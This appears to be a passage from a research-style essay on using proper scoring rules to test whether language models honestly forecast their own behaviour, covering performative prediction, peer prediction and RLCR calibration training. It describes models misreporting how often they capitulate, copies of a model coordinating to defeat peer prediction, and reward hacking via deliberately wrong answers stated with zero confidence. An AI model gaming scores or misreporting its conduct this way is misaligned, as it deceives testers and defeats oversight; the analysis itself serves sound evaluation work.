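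Risk aversion doesn't seem to be the reason, since participants' attitudes to risk didn't predict who misreported. Some participants said they stayed at 50% because it secured a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn came up. The calculator helped, which suggests that part of the trouble was combining the two chances. From the rates in the table, Danz and colleagues attribute the false reports on uneven chances roughly as follows: a quarter to difficulty combining the chances, 38% to the task itself, and 37% to something else about the incentives, such as a liking for hedging. In a separate test that didn't ask about beliefs, participants chose directly among the pairs of winning chances, and most didn't pick the one with the highest overall chance.

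The ordinary quadratic rule did no better. When the chances were uneven, 39.2% of reports were false if participants saw the payment numbers and 25.6% if they didn't. The distortion also affected beliefs that participants formed themselves. When asked how likely they were to win an addition contest, men put their chances 15 percentage points higher than women with the same performance. In a group that saw the payment numbers, the gap was 4 points and could have been due to chance.

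The theorem only covers people who maximize their chance of winning, and many participants evidently didn't, so these results don't contradict it. They do show that a rule can meet every mathematical requirement and still make reports worse. A language model may react differently from a student, but a tester can use the same method. Before asking the model about itself, the tester can tell it a probability, describe the scoring, and check whether it reports the same number.

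### Training on a score and being told about one

For a language model, an "incentive" can be a score used in training or one described in a prompt. Wu (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, similarly distinguishes between using a scoring rule as a mechanism for a strategic agent and using it as a loss function for machine learning. These two uses support different conclusions.

If the forecast r is a number the network computes, gradient descent adjusts the weights after each training run to move r in the direction that would have improved the score. Under the quadratic rule, the slope of the score is 2(y − r), where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Over many runs this averages 2(q − r), where q is the actual probability. So on average, training raises r when it is too low and lowers it when it is too high, and the average slope is zero only at r = q. If q is 40%, the average slope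 is 0.70 at a forecast of 5% and 0.10 at 35%.

The belief p doesn't appear in this calculation. Training on a strictly proper score pulls forecasts towards the actual frequencies, so it primarily guarantees accuracy. One condition, Wu points out, is that the model must be able to represent the best possible predictor. A network that couldn't distinguish history questions from arithmetic questions would at best learn to predict 40% for both, even if it gave in on 60% of the first and 20% of the second.

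A guarantee of accuracy gives some support to a claim about honesty. If the network contained information pointing to 40% but still put out 5%, using that information would raise its score, so training would tend to make the forecast use it. After successful training, the forecast should therefore be close to the best estimate the model can make. But training can stop early, and the argument covers only questions like the ones in training. Reinforcement learning also can only strengthen answers that the model produces, so if the model writes "5%" on every attempt, there is no better-scoring forecast to reinforce.

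Training can also create the equivalent of outside stakes. If the reward includes the quadratic score and a penalty of k × r for unflattering forecasts, training pulls the forecast towards q − k/2. With q = 0.40 and k = 0.2, this moves the optimal forecast from 40% to 30%, even if the model has no intent to deceive. This is one reason to reward honesty separately from everything else.

Risk attitude matters less here, because the standard aim in reinforcement learning is the highest average reward, which is risk-neutral.

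A model that only reads about the score in a prompt is more like the students in Pittsburgh. The original theorem applies to it if it has a belief, understands the rule, and picks its answer to maximize its expected score. The prompt doesn't make any of this true. A model might forecast more carefully after reading about a Brier score because the people who mention Brier scores in its training text forecast carefully.

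A tester can use improper rules to check whether the chat model pursues the score described in its prompt. A forecaster that believes 40% and maximises its expected score reports 0% under the linear score and 57% under a quadratic score that counts double when the model gives in. The tester could describe each of these rules to the model in turn. If its forecasts moved to about 0% and 57%, that would be good evidence that it pursues whatever score the prompt describes. If they stayed at 40%, the description wouldn't be producing the answer. The 40% could still be honest, out of habit or because training favoured it, but the tester couldn't cite the strict properness of the prompted rule as a reason to trust it.

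### When the tester records the wrong outcome

In a large test, the grader that decides whether the chat model gave in is often another program. Suppose the grader misses one in five of the runs where the model gives in, and never makes the opposite mistake. A model that gives in on 40% of runs will then be recorded as giving in on 32%. If the model can account for the grader's errors, a strictly proper score rewards it for forecasting 32% rather than 40%, because the score depends on the recorded outcomes.

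Liu, Wang and Chen (2020), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, show how to correct the score when the error rates are known. Let a be the chance that the grader misses a real case of giving in, and b the chance that it records one that didn't happen. With S as the ordinary score, the corrected score is

[(1 − b)S(r,1) − aS(r,0)] / (1 − a − b) if the grader records "gave in", and

[(1 − a)S(r,0) − bS(r,1)] / (1 − a − b) if it records "held out".

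The formula overcorrects on some runs to make up for the grader's mistakes on others. With a = 0.2 and b = 0, a forecast of 40% scores −0.41 when the grader records "gave in" and −0.16 when it doesn't. The average is 0.32 × (−0.41) + 0.68 × (−0.16) = −0.24, the same as with a perfect grader. A forecast of 32% averages −0.2464, so the honest forecast of 40% again has the higher average.

The correction makes scores noisier because it divides by 1 − a − b. If a and b add up to 1, the grader's record contains no information about the outcome, and no formula can recover it. The correction also requires the grader's errors to be independent of the forecaster's information, given the true outcome. If the chat model can predict which of its capitulations are subtle enough for the grader to miss, the correction no longer works.

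### When there is no outcome to record

Some questions about a model have no observable outcome. If a tester asks how likely it is that the model meant to mislead a user, or that it was in distress, no test run shows whether the answer was right, so there is no y to put into the score. Replacing the hidden state with something visible, such as whether the model told the user something false, changes the question. The score then rewards an accurate forecast of false statements, which a model can make without revealing anything about its intentions.

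Another approach, called peer prediction, scores each person's report against other people's reports. It works because someone's private impression is also evidence about what others have seen.

Suppose several judges read transcripts and decide whether the model meant to mislead the user. It did in 40% of the transcripts, and each judge's first impression is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. A judge whose impression is "yes" should then expect another judge to share it with probability 64%. If the first judge's impression is "no", the probability that the other's is "yes" is only 29%. The organizer knows these figures and treats a report of "yes" as a 64% forecast that a second judge will say yes, and a report of "no" as a 29% forecast. A strictly proper rule then scores the forecast against what the second judge says. Under the quadratic score, a judge who thinks "yes" but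 says "no" loses about 0.35², or 0.12, in expected score.

This reasoning assumes that the second judge is honest. If all the other judges say "no" to everything, 29% is always the better forecast, so saying "no" to everything is the best reply. Honest reporting is one of several equilibria, and in some of the others the reports contain no information.

The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, doesn't need an organizer who knows the figures. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how many others will give each answer. Accurate predictions earn points, and so do answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. If everyone predicts that 20% will say yes and 30% do, every "yes" scores ln(0.30/0.20), about 0.41, and every "no" scores ln(0.70/0.80), about −0.13. People tend to take their own opinion as a sign that others share it, so they expect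 their honest answer to be the surprisingly common one. The method needs many respondents who start from the same background beliefs and expect each other to be honest.

Liu and colleagues treat another respondent's report as a mislabelled outcome and apply the correction for an unreliable grader. If respondents give probabilities, the procedure first converts that report into a yes or no by a random draw. It works out the error rates from how often respondents agree, without using the true outcomes. In the invented example, a judge says yes to 44% of the transcripts, two judges both say yes to 28%, and three all say yes to about 21%. These three figures imply that judges say yes to 80% of one kind of transcript and 20% of the other. To tell which kind is misleading, we also need to know whether misleading transcripts are more or less common than the rest.

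With enough tasks and respondents, honest reporting is the best strategy even if some other respondents are dishonest, as long as the others' reports contain some information about the truth on average. In tests on 14 sets of real human forecasts, the method measured forecasters' accuracy better than other peer prediction methods. It assumes that there are many similar tasks and that each respondent uses the same strategy on all of them.

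### Why copies of one model can't vouch for each other

Wu suggests that developers who lack good human labels might use peer prediction on language models. These methods assume that respondents' information is independent once the truth is fixed, so that two judges who both wrongly say yes do so by coincidence. The easiest peers to obtain for a language model are more copies of it, but copies violate this assumption. Liu and colleagues state that if respondents have "side information" they can use to coordinate, no mechanism can guarantee honest predictions without access to the truth. Copies of a model can coordinate without communicating because they have the same weights.

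Suppose the judges are replaced with copies that always give the same answer to the same transcript, and each copy is still right only 80% of the time. One copy says yes to 44% of the transcripts, two copies both say yes to 44%, and all three say yes to 44%. The procedure calculates error rates of zero from these figures, because perfect judges would also agree on every transcript.

Making the copies answer more randomly doesn't solve this. The random draws are independent, but their probabilities come from the same weights, so the procedure recovers whatever makes "yes" likely under those weights. That may be an evasive tone that has little to do with intent. If training has made the model deny bad intentions, every copy will predict that the others will deny them too, and a denial will score well.

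Models from different developers would be better peers, though they may have learned some of the same mistakes from overlapping training text. Their reports about the first model's intentions can also be based only on what it wrote and did. If an intention left no trace there, those reports contain no information about it, and scoring against them can't reward the first model for reporting it.

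## When the forecaster can influence the outcome

The honesty guarantee depends on the forecaster being unable to influence the outcome, just as someone who forecasts rain can't make it rain. In his 1956 paper on paying a weatherman, McCarthy explicitly assumed that neither the forecaster nor the client "can influence the predicted event" (quoted in Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025, *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*).

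The proof that a rule is strictly proper relies on this no-influence assumption. It holds p fixed and finds the report r that maximizes the expected score, p × S(r,1) + (1 − p) × S(r,0). If changing the report would change the probability of the event, p depends on r and the comparison between reports is no longer valid.

As before, the expected quadratic score of a forecaster who knows the actual probability q is

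−(r − q)² − q(1 − q).

The first term penalizes inaccuracy and the second penalizes unpredictability. The second term is zero when the event is certain to happen or certain not to. A weather forecaster can reduce only the first term, but a forecaster with some influence over q can reduce both, and may score best by accepting a little inaccuracy to make the outcome more predictable.

The score gives the forecaster a stake in the outcome. After reporting r, the forecaster scores −(1 − r)² if the event happens and −r² if it doesn't, a difference of 2r − 1. Someone who has forecast 30% therefore scores 0.4 more if the event doesn't happen. (Under other rules the difference is G′(r), the slope of the rule's convex curve.) This stake can do harm only if the forecaster can act on it, which may be possible when other people's reactions to the forecast affect the outcome or when the forecast is about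 the forecaster's own conduct.

### Forecasts that move the outcome

A forecast of heavy traffic may send drivers onto another road, and a forecast of high inflation may make people buy early, which pushes prices up. Researchers call a forecast performative if it changes the probability of what it predicts.

Let f(r) be the probability of the event after the forecaster reports r. If the forecaster knows how people will react, f(r) is also the probability it assigns to the event once it has settled on reporting r. An honest report must therefore satisfy r = f(r). Such a report is a fixed point, a forecast that remains accurate after it has influenced the outcome.

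Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, and the probability of a run is

f(r) = r − 1.5(r − 0.1)(r − 0.6)(r − 0.9).

This function has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. If the AI says 10%, most readers leave their money where it is and the chance of a run is 10%. If it says 90%, enough of them withdraw to make 90% correct. A forecast of 60% is also accurate, but it is unstable. After a forecast of 50% the actual probability is 47.6%, and after a forecast of 70% it is 71.8%. An AI that kept revising its forecast to match the resulting probability would move toward 10% if it started below 60%, and toward 90% if it started above.

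Honesty doesn't determine which of the three fixed points (10%, 60% or 90%) the AI should report, although the choice would matter a great deal to the bank's customers. The expected quadratic score is −0.09 for an honest forecast of 10% or 90%, and −0.24 for 60%. An AI that maximised its expected score would instead say that a run is certain, which would make the probability of a run 94.6% and give an expected score of −0.054, the highest available. The best forecast at the low end is about 3%, with an expected score of −0.078.

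If f is continuous, it has at least one fixed point, because its graph must meet the diagonal somewhere between 0 and 1. If the absolute value of its slope also stays below some constant less than 1, there is exactly one. If f jumps, there may be none. Boeken and colleagues describe a simplified epidemic in which policymakers impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of an outbreak is above 50%. Distancing always prevents the outbreak, and without it the outbreak always happens. Any forecast above 50% therefore makes the actual probability 0%, and any other forecast makes it 100%, so no forecast can be correct.

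### A weak influence is enough

Honest forecasts can lose out even when there is only one fixed point and people react only slightly. Suppose that

f(r) = 0.3 + 0.2(r − 0.3).

Each percentage point added to the forecast raises the actual probability by a fifth of a point. The only fixed point is 30%. The expected quadratic score for a forecast r is −0.6r² + 0.28r − 0.24, which is highest at r = 0.28/1.2, or about 0.233.

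| Report | Actual probability | Penalty for inaccuracy | Penalty for unpredictability | Expected score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 30% | 0 | 0.2100 | −0.2100 |
| 23.3% | 28.7% | 0.0028 | 0.2045 | −0.2073 |
| 20% | 28% | 0.0064 | 0.2016 | −0.2080 |
| 10% | 26% | 0.0256 | 0.1924 | −0.2180 |

A forecaster who reports 23.3% believes that the probability is 28.7%, so the report is dishonest even though the forecaster has no outside stake and the rule is strictly proper. The gain is only 0.0027, but as with an outside stake, a little shading by itself barely lowers the expected score, while any reduction in the actual probability raises it, because the forecaster scores 0.4 more if the event doesn't happen.

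Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, gives a formula for cases like this one. If the fixed point is m and the slope of f is α, the best report under the quadratic score is

m − α(1 − 2m)/(2 − 4α),

cut off at 0% and 100%, as long as α is below 0.5. With m = 0.3, the best report falls to 0% once α reaches 0.375, even though the event would still happen almost 19% of the time. If m is above 50%, the forecaster gains by exaggerating upwards instead, so a fixed point of 70% and a slope of 0.2 lead to a report of about 77%. Only at m = 50% is the honest report best.

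The logarithmic score doesn't solve the problem. With the same response function as in the table, the forecaster's best report is about 24.8%, but the actual probability is then about 29.0%.

Influence can also push reports towards 50%. Chan considers forecasts that backfire. For example, a near-certain forecast that a candidate will win might keep her supporters at home. In this model, a forecast of 0% or 100% makes the event's probability 50%, and a forecast of 50% has no effect. If the event's original probability is 30%, the best report under the quadratic score is about 35%, which makes the actual probability about 32%. A tester who doesn't know how people react to forecasts therefore can't tell whether a forecast is too high or too low.

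Chan also adds a penalty for reports that differ from the original probability, which might represent the risk of failing an audit. A bigger penalty brings the best report closer to that probability, but the two are equal only if the original probability is 0%, 50% or 100%. At other probabilities, a small enough deviation still benefits the forecaster because the penalty has zero slope at the original probability.

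### How dishonest the best report can be

Oesterheld and colleagues show that these examples are typical. For every strictly proper rule and every probability strictly between 0% and 100%, there is a response function whose only fixed point is that probability, yet a different report has a higher expected score. This can happen even if people react weakly to the forecast.

They also prove that, under mild conditions, the best report is almost never a fixed point between 0% and 100%. At such a fixed point, a small change in the report has no first-order effect on the score through accuracy. It does change the expected score by influencing the event, at a rate equal to the slope of f times the forecaster's stake in the event, f′(r) × G′(r). The fixed point can be best only if this product is zero, which requires either that a small change in the report has no effect on the outcome or that the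 forecaster has no stake. With the quadratic score, the forecaster has no stake only at 50%. For a smooth response function drawn at random from a suitably spread-out distribution, the probability of such a coincidence is zero.

How far the best report is from the truth depends on the strength of the influence. For two outcomes, the error is at most

|f′(r)| × |G′(r)| / G″(r),

or the influence times the stake, divided by the curvature of the rule. Under the quadratic score this is |f′(r)| × |r − 0.5|, so the error can't be more than half the slope of f. In the example above it is 0.2 × 0.267, or 5.3 percentage points, which is exactly the gap between 23.3% and 28.7%. If the slope is never more than L in size, and L is below 1, dividing the error by 1 − L limits the distance from the fixed point. Here that gives 5.3/0.8, or 6.7 points.

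For two outcomes, a designer can make the error as small as they like by choosing a rule whose curvature is large compared with its slope everywhere. Exponential curves have this property. If G′(r) = e^(20r), then G′/G″ is 1/20, so when each one-point increase in the report raises the actual probability by 0.2 points, the error is at most one percentage point. In the example, the best report becomes 31.25% and the actual probability 30.25%.

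But this rule penalises the same small error about 28 times as heavily near 67% as near 50%. Halving the permitted error would square that ratio. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a guarantee has this defect, and that the defect grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. They note that a human forecaster might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near one probability and a few cents near another. An AI trained on such a score might forecast well only near probabilities where small errors change the score substantially.

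An exponential rule also rewards some honest forecasts more than others. An honest forecaster's expected score is G(r), which rises with r for this curve, so in the bank example the 90% fixed point would score higher than the 10% one. A mirror-image rule would reverse this, but someone would still have to choose which of the two rules to use.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that with three or more outcomes, no strictly proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small if the designer knows only a limit on how strongly the forecast can move the probabilities. When the influence is weak, the unavoidable error is at least proportional to that limit.

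They also simulated response functions for five outcomes. Out of 1,000 random linear functions, they found the best quadratic-score report for 948 within the time limit. The distance between the report and the actual probabilities (the square root of the sum of the squared errors over all five outcomes) averaged 0.10, and a quarter of the distances were above 0.138. They conclude that errors greater than 5 to 10% are common in this toy setting. Real forecasts may have much less influence than these random functions, which weren't modelled on any actual audience.

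Even if a correct forecast is certain to exist, ordinary proper rules may not elicit it. Boeken and colleagues show this for forecasts conditional on how people respond. An epidemiologist could forecast infections with and without distancing, and neither figure would depend on what she announced. But if policymakers use her figures to choose a policy, she can steer them towards the one whose result is easier to predict.

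### When the forecaster produces the outcome

The chat model can influence the outcome directly because it is forecasting its own conduct. Suppose it can choose both its report r and the rate q at which it gives in and abandons a correct answer. Its best report is r = q whatever rate it chooses, so it forecasts honestly and its expected score is G(q). Under the quadratic score, G(q) is −0.24 at a rate of 40% and reaches its maximum of 0 at either 0% or 100%, so the model can get a perfect score by abandoning every correct answer and forecasting that it will.

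Changing the rule doesn't solve this, because G is strictly convex for every strictly proper rule, so its highest point is always at a rate of 0% or 100%. An honest forecaster can therefore always score better by making its conduct more predictable in at least one direction.

Changing one's conduct usually has a cost, however. A person might have to give up something they enjoy, and a model might lose reward for other things it is training to do. Take another invented model that gives in 30% of the time when nobody scores its forecasts. Suppose that any other rate costs it 5(q − 0.30)², so that its expected total is

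−q(1 − q) − 5(q − 0.30)².

The slope of the total with respect to q is 2 − 8q, which is zero at q = 0.25. If the model stays at 30%, its total is −0.21. Moving to 25% raises its expected score to −0.1875, and subtracting 0.0125 for the change gives a total of −0.20.

The model then forecasts 25% and gives in on about 25 of 100 runs. Its forecast is honest and accurate, and once it has made the forecast it has no reason to act differently. But the scoring has changed the behaviour the tester wanted to measure.

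The score is higher for predictable conduct, whether or not that conduct is good. A developer who wants fewer capitulations might be pleased with this reduction, but if the model's natural rate were 70%, the same calculation would raise it to 75%.

Multiplying the score helps against outside stakes but makes this problem worse. If the score counts double, the model with a natural rate of 30% chooses a rate of about 17%. If it counts triple, the model never gives in. A tester therefore has to weigh the stronger incentive for honest forecasts that a larger multiplier provides against its greater effect on the model's behaviour.

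The chat model can also change its conduct without changing the overall rate. Suppose it makes a separate forecast for each run after seeing the question. It could pick a recognisable kind of question that makes up 40% of the test, give in on all of those, and hold out on the rest. Forecasts of 100% for the first group and 0% for the rest would then always be correct. The model would still give in on 40% of runs, but its average score would rise from −0.24 to 0. To notice the change, the tester would have to compare the results question by question with those of an unscored test.

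Reinforcement learning can produce these changes even if the model never plans them. Suppose one reward covers a whole run, both the forecast and the reply that follows. If the model forecasts a 40% chance of giving in, holding out scores −0.16 and giving in scores −0.36, so training makes holding out more likely. At a forecast of 5%, the difference grows to 0.9. For forecasts above 50%, training makes giving in more likely. A badly chosen reward can also favour deliberately wrong answers, because the model can forecast with confidence that they are wrong. Developers can prevent some of this by controlling which parts of the run the score affects.

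### A worker who forecasts her own day

Oka, Todo and colleagues (2014), in *Predicting Own Action*, studied the same effect in people. A client asks a worker to forecast whether she will photograph a certain place in the daytime or at night, and pays her by a strictly proper rule. The next day she sees the weather and decides. There is a 70% chance of sun, a 20% chance of cloud and a 10% chance of rain. The shoot is worth this much to her, before any payment for the forecast:

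| | Sun | Cloud | Rain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Daytime | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Night | 0 | 5 | 8 |

Without a forecast, she would work in the daytime if it was sunny and at night if it rained, and would have no preference if it was cloudy. If the client uses a spherical score with a maximum of 5, she does best by forecasting a 90% chance of daytime and always working in the daytime when it is cloudy. Her expected total is then 13.33, compared with 12.92 if she tosses a coin on cloudy days and forecasts 80%. The score therefore gives her a reason to stop tossing a coin, and she loses nothing by stopping because she has no preference on cloudy days.

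If the maximum payment is 10, she does best by forecasting 100% and working in the daytime whatever the weather. When it rains, she gives up a night shoot worth 8 to her for a daytime shoot worth nothing. Her forecast is perfectly accurate, but only because the payment gives her a reason to work in the daytime even when it rains.

Oka and colleagues prove that strictly proper rules are the only rules that always give a worker who maximises her expected total a reason to act as she forecast. They also ran simulations in which workers faced situations the workers hadn't foreseen. The larger the possible reward from the score, the more often the workers still chose an action they had given some probability.

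This is useful for the client, who wants to know when the photograph will arrive. An electricity supplier that asks customers to forecast their own use would benefit in the same way. But someone testing a chat model wants to know what it does with users, when nobody is scoring its forecasts.

A difference between how the chat model behaves under scoring and how it behaves with users can hide a false self-report. Suppose the model tells users that it gives in 5% of the time but actually gives in to them 40% of the time. If it lowers its rate to 5% under scoring and forecasts 5%, the self-report, the self-forecast and the measured rate all agree, even though what it told users is false.

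McCarthy's weatherman could not influence the event, but McCarthy later considered people who can. In his 1981 letter, he conjectured that if a business depends entirely on one contractor, the only way to motivate the contractor fully is to sell him the business. A proper score, by contrast, gives forecasters a stake in the accuracy of their forecasts, but not in the good or harm their conduct does to others.

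### Dice that nobody checks

People don't always exploit this kind of control. In *Honest Lies*, Hao and Houser (2011) asked participants to forecast the roll of a fair four-sided die and paid them by a quadratic rule. Someone who gave each face 25% received $15.63 whatever came up. Someone who gave one face 40% and the others 20% each received $19 if the favoured face came up and $14 if it didn't. Someone who gave one face 100% received $25 if it came up and nothing if it didn't.

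In the control group, the experimenter checked the roll. In the other group, the experimenter left the room, and participants rolled as often as they liked and wrote down what they claimed was their first roll. They knew this before they made their forecasts. Anyone who cared only about money should have put 100% on one face and then reported that face, to guarantee themselves $25.

Hardly anyone in the unchecked group made a forecast that looked dishonest. In the control group, 69 of 70 participants gave no face more than 50%, so Hao and Houser treated 50% as the upper limit for a forecast that looked honest. In the unchecked group, 95% stayed within that limit. About a third of each group gave all four faces 25%, and the two groups' forecasts showed no statistically detectable difference.

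In the unchecked group, 71% of reported rolls named a highest-paying face, when honest reports should have produced 30%. (The expected rate is presumably above 25% because some people gave two faces the same top probability.) In the control group, the rate was 36%, close to the 32% expected. Among the 52 people in the unchecked group who hadn't given every face 25%, a statistical classification estimated that 44% told the truth. Most of the others seem to have claimed the highest pay their forecast allowed, rather than just one step more than their actual roll paid. But because their forecasts were so cautious, they gave up about $6 of the possible $25.

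Hao and Houser conclude that nearly everyone wanted to appear honest and fewer than half cared about being honest. Whatever their motive, the participants made forecasts that were reasonable for a fair die but poor predictions of what they would write down. The forecasters in the theory, by contrast, change their conduct and forecast it accurately. A tester who compared the participants' forecasts with their reports would find a mismatch even though the scoring rule was strictly proper.

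A forecast can also affect the forecaster's conduct for reasons unrelated to the score. Hao and Houser (2017), in *Perceptions, intentions, and cheating*, found that people may behave better if they first have to announce what they will do, even if the announced action may be dishonest. Independent evaluators were also more likely to see an action as dishonest if the person had announced it beforehand. Neither experiment involved language models. A model trained only on its score would have no appearance of honesty to protect, but one also trained on human text and ratings might act as if it did.

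### The view that a model's outputs are predictions it makes true

Some people who study language models think self-prediction is part of everything a model does, because each of its actions is a prediction that it then makes true.

This is literally correct for single tokens, because the software draws each token according to the network's own probabilities. If the network gives "Sorry" a 40% chance of coming next, "Sorry" comes next 40% of the time. So when a model writes its own text, f(r) = r, and every forecast is a fixed point. In basic training, other people have already written the text, so the no-influence assumption holds and the logarithmic score rewards accurate forecasts as usual.

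Suppose a developer used the logarithmic score to reward a model for predicting the text it was writing. An accurate forecast would have an expected score of −0.673 if the model chose between two tokens with probabilities of 40% and 60%, but 0 if it was certain to choose one of them. The model would therefore score best by always writing the same thing.

Supporters of the view extend it from tokens to actions. If I believe I am about to pick up a glass, I probably will, whereas believing that the sun will rise has no effect on the sun. On this account, an action is a belief that a system can make true by holding it, and a goal is an expected outcome that depends on the system's actions. A chat model that expects an assistant in its position to stand firm would write what a firm assistant writes, without needing a separate desire to do so.

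A model's self-report could influence the behavior it describes. If a model writes "I rarely give in" at the start of a conversation, giving in later would be out of character with what it wrote. If the model continues the text consistently, making the claim makes it more likely to be true.

However, a token probability is a forecast of the token, not of the behavior the token describes. Suppose the chat model has a 90% chance of writing "5%" when someone asks how often it gives in. The network has correctly predicted that it will usually write "5%", but the 90% doesn't measure how often it gives in. Stated self-predictions can fail, as Llama-3.3-70B's forecasts of 0% did.

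Reinforcement learning also makes the word "prediction" less apt, because the token probabilities then reflect which replies earned a high reward, not just which text was likely to come next. The account of goals also has a gap. Someone can try hard to win a race they expect to lose, so expecting an outcome can't be necessary for having it as a goal.

A tester can find out whether the chat model's words affect its conduct without settling this debate. The tester can run the same questions with a forecast of 40% already in the conversation, and again with a forecast of 5%. If the model gives in equally often in both conditions, the forecast probably has little effect. If it gives in 40% of the time after the 40% forecast and 33% of the time after the 5% forecast, the slope of f is about 7/35, or 0.2. (To tell 33% from 40% with reasonable confidence, the tester would need nearly 400 runs of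 each kind.) By Chan's formula, the best report under the quadratic score would then be about 37% instead of 40%. An influence of that size could explain a small discrepancy, but not a forecast of 5% from a model that gives in 40% of the time.

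## Rewarding a model for accurate confidence in its own answers

The best-studied use of proper scores on a model's own output is simpler than the pushback test. A model answers a question and states the probability r that its answer is right, and an answer key determines whether the answer is right (y = 1) or wrong (y = 0). The model still influences the outcome, because it chooses the answer, but it is fine for the reward to change that choice as long as the model gives more right answers.

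### How RLCR trains a model

Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually gives a model 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wild guess then never does worse than admitting ignorance, and a model earns the same whether it sounds sure or doubtful. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a quadratic score to this reward. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), has five steps:

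1. The prompt asks the model to reason about a question, answer it, analyse what might be wrong with the answer, and state its confidence as a number from 0 to 1.
2. The model writes 32 responses to each question.
3. A program compares each answer with the key.
4. Each response earns y − (r − y)², plus a reward for following the format.
5. Training makes responses that earned more than the average for their question more likely, and the others less likely.

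At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81. At 40% confidence, the figures are 0.64 and −0.16.

Damani and colleagues prove two things about this reward. For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the probability that the answer is right. This follows from the strict properness of the quadratic score, since the point for correctness doesn't depend on r. And if the model always states its confidence accurately, the answer most likely to be right has the highest expected reward. With probability p of being right, the expected reward is

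p − p(1 − p) = p²,

which rises with p, so a better answer always pays.

### When a deliberately wrong answer pays

A model can guarantee a wrong answer, for example by leaving it blank. If it then states a confidence of 0, its forecast is perfect, but it earns 0 under RLCR. An honest attempt with probability p of being correct earns p² on average, which is more if p is above 0.

Without the point for correctness, an honest attempt would earn −p(1 − p) on average, which is never above 0. Damani and colleagues tried this on a model that already answered 63% of their test questions correctly. After training on the quadratic score alone, the model gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, so its calibration was perfect but its accuracy was zero.

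Giving a point for a correct answer doesn't always make an honest attempt the best choice if the calibration term has too much weight. If the model's answer has probability p of being correct and the quadratic score has weight w, an honest attempt earns p − wp(1 − p) on average. A deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence earns 0, so the honest attempt is better only if p is greater than 1 − 1/w. At a weight of 2, the deliberately wrong answer earns more whenever p is below 50%. The logarithmic score has the same problem even at a weight of 1. The expected reward for an honest attempt is then p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is above 0 only when p is more than about 64.8%.

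| Chance that the answer is right | Quadratic, weight 1 | Quadratic, weight 2 | Logarithmic, weight 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% (deliberately wrong) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.010 | −0.080 | −0.225 |
| 25% | 0.063 | −0.125 | −0.312 |
| 40% | 0.160 | −0.080 | −0.273 |
| 60% | 0.360 | 0.120 | −0.073 |
| 80% | 0.640 | 0.480 | 0.300 |

Damani and colleagues give a general condition for avoiding this. At any stated confidence r, the calibration score for a wrong answer may exceed the score for a right answer by no more than the reward for correctness. For the quadratic score, the excess is 1 − 2r, which is never more than 1. RLCR's reward for correctness is 1, so it just meets the condition. If the quadratic score is given a weight of 2, the condition fails when r is below 25%. With the logarithmic score at a weight of 1, it fails when r is below about 26.9%.

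These figures are lower than 50% and 64.8% because the condition compares each answer with a slightly better one. In the weight-2 column, the expected reward falls until p reaches 25%, then rises, returning to 0 at 50%. Between 25% and 50%, the model would earn more reward by leaving the answer blank, even though improving it slightly raises the expected reward. If a rule meets the condition at every confidence, the model can't gain by making an answer slightly worse or by leaving it blank.

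With the unmodified logarithmic score, no finite reward for correctness ensures that a model always expects to earn more by giving the answer it thinks most likely to be right. At low confidence, a wrong answer scores higher than a right one, and this gap grows without limit as the confidence approaches 0. If the model's chance of being right is below a break-even point, it expects to earn more by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. Making the reward for correctness five times as large would lower that point from about 65% to 1.8%, but not to zero.

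Damani and colleagues compared the quadratic and logarithmic scores on a toy task. They showed a model up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and asked it to predict the next draw. The prompt also allowed it to answer −1, which was never right, with a confidence of 0. The model trained with the quadratic score predicted 34.4% of draws correctly. With the logarithmic score, it answered −1 almost every time and got none right.

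On ordinary questions, however, a model trained with the logarithmic score kept trying to answer correctly and reached 59.5% accuracy, compared with 62.1% for the quadratic score. The toy prompt may have led the model to stop trying by mentioning an option it wouldn't otherwise have tried.

### How much RLCR improves

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba. Damani and colleagues trained one version on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the essential paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six other sets of trivia, maths, science and common-sense questions.

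The table gives the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across ten bands of answers grouped by confidence. An error of 0.37 means that confidence and accuracy differ by 37 percentage points on average.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other sets | Calibration error on other sets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
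| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, plus a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

A second version, trained on 15,000 maths problems, had a calibration error of 0.10 on maths, compared with 0.26 after correctness-only training. Accuracy was almost the same, at 72.7% and 72.9%.

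The calibration figures make RLCR look better at judging individual answers than it is. On HotpotQA its average quadratic score was −0.21, up from −0.37 for correctness-only training. But a model with 62% accuracy that stated 62% confidence every time would have scored about −0.235. Most of the improvement could therefore come from learning a single number. RLCR did learn somewhat more than that. Given a right and a wrong answer picked at random, it was more confident in the right one 69% of the time, where chance is 50%. (Researchers call this measure AUROC. It is the ranking accuracy of the confidences.)

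The reward affected calibration more than the instructions did. Asking the model rewarded only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence lowered its calibration error slightly, from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even without this analysis.

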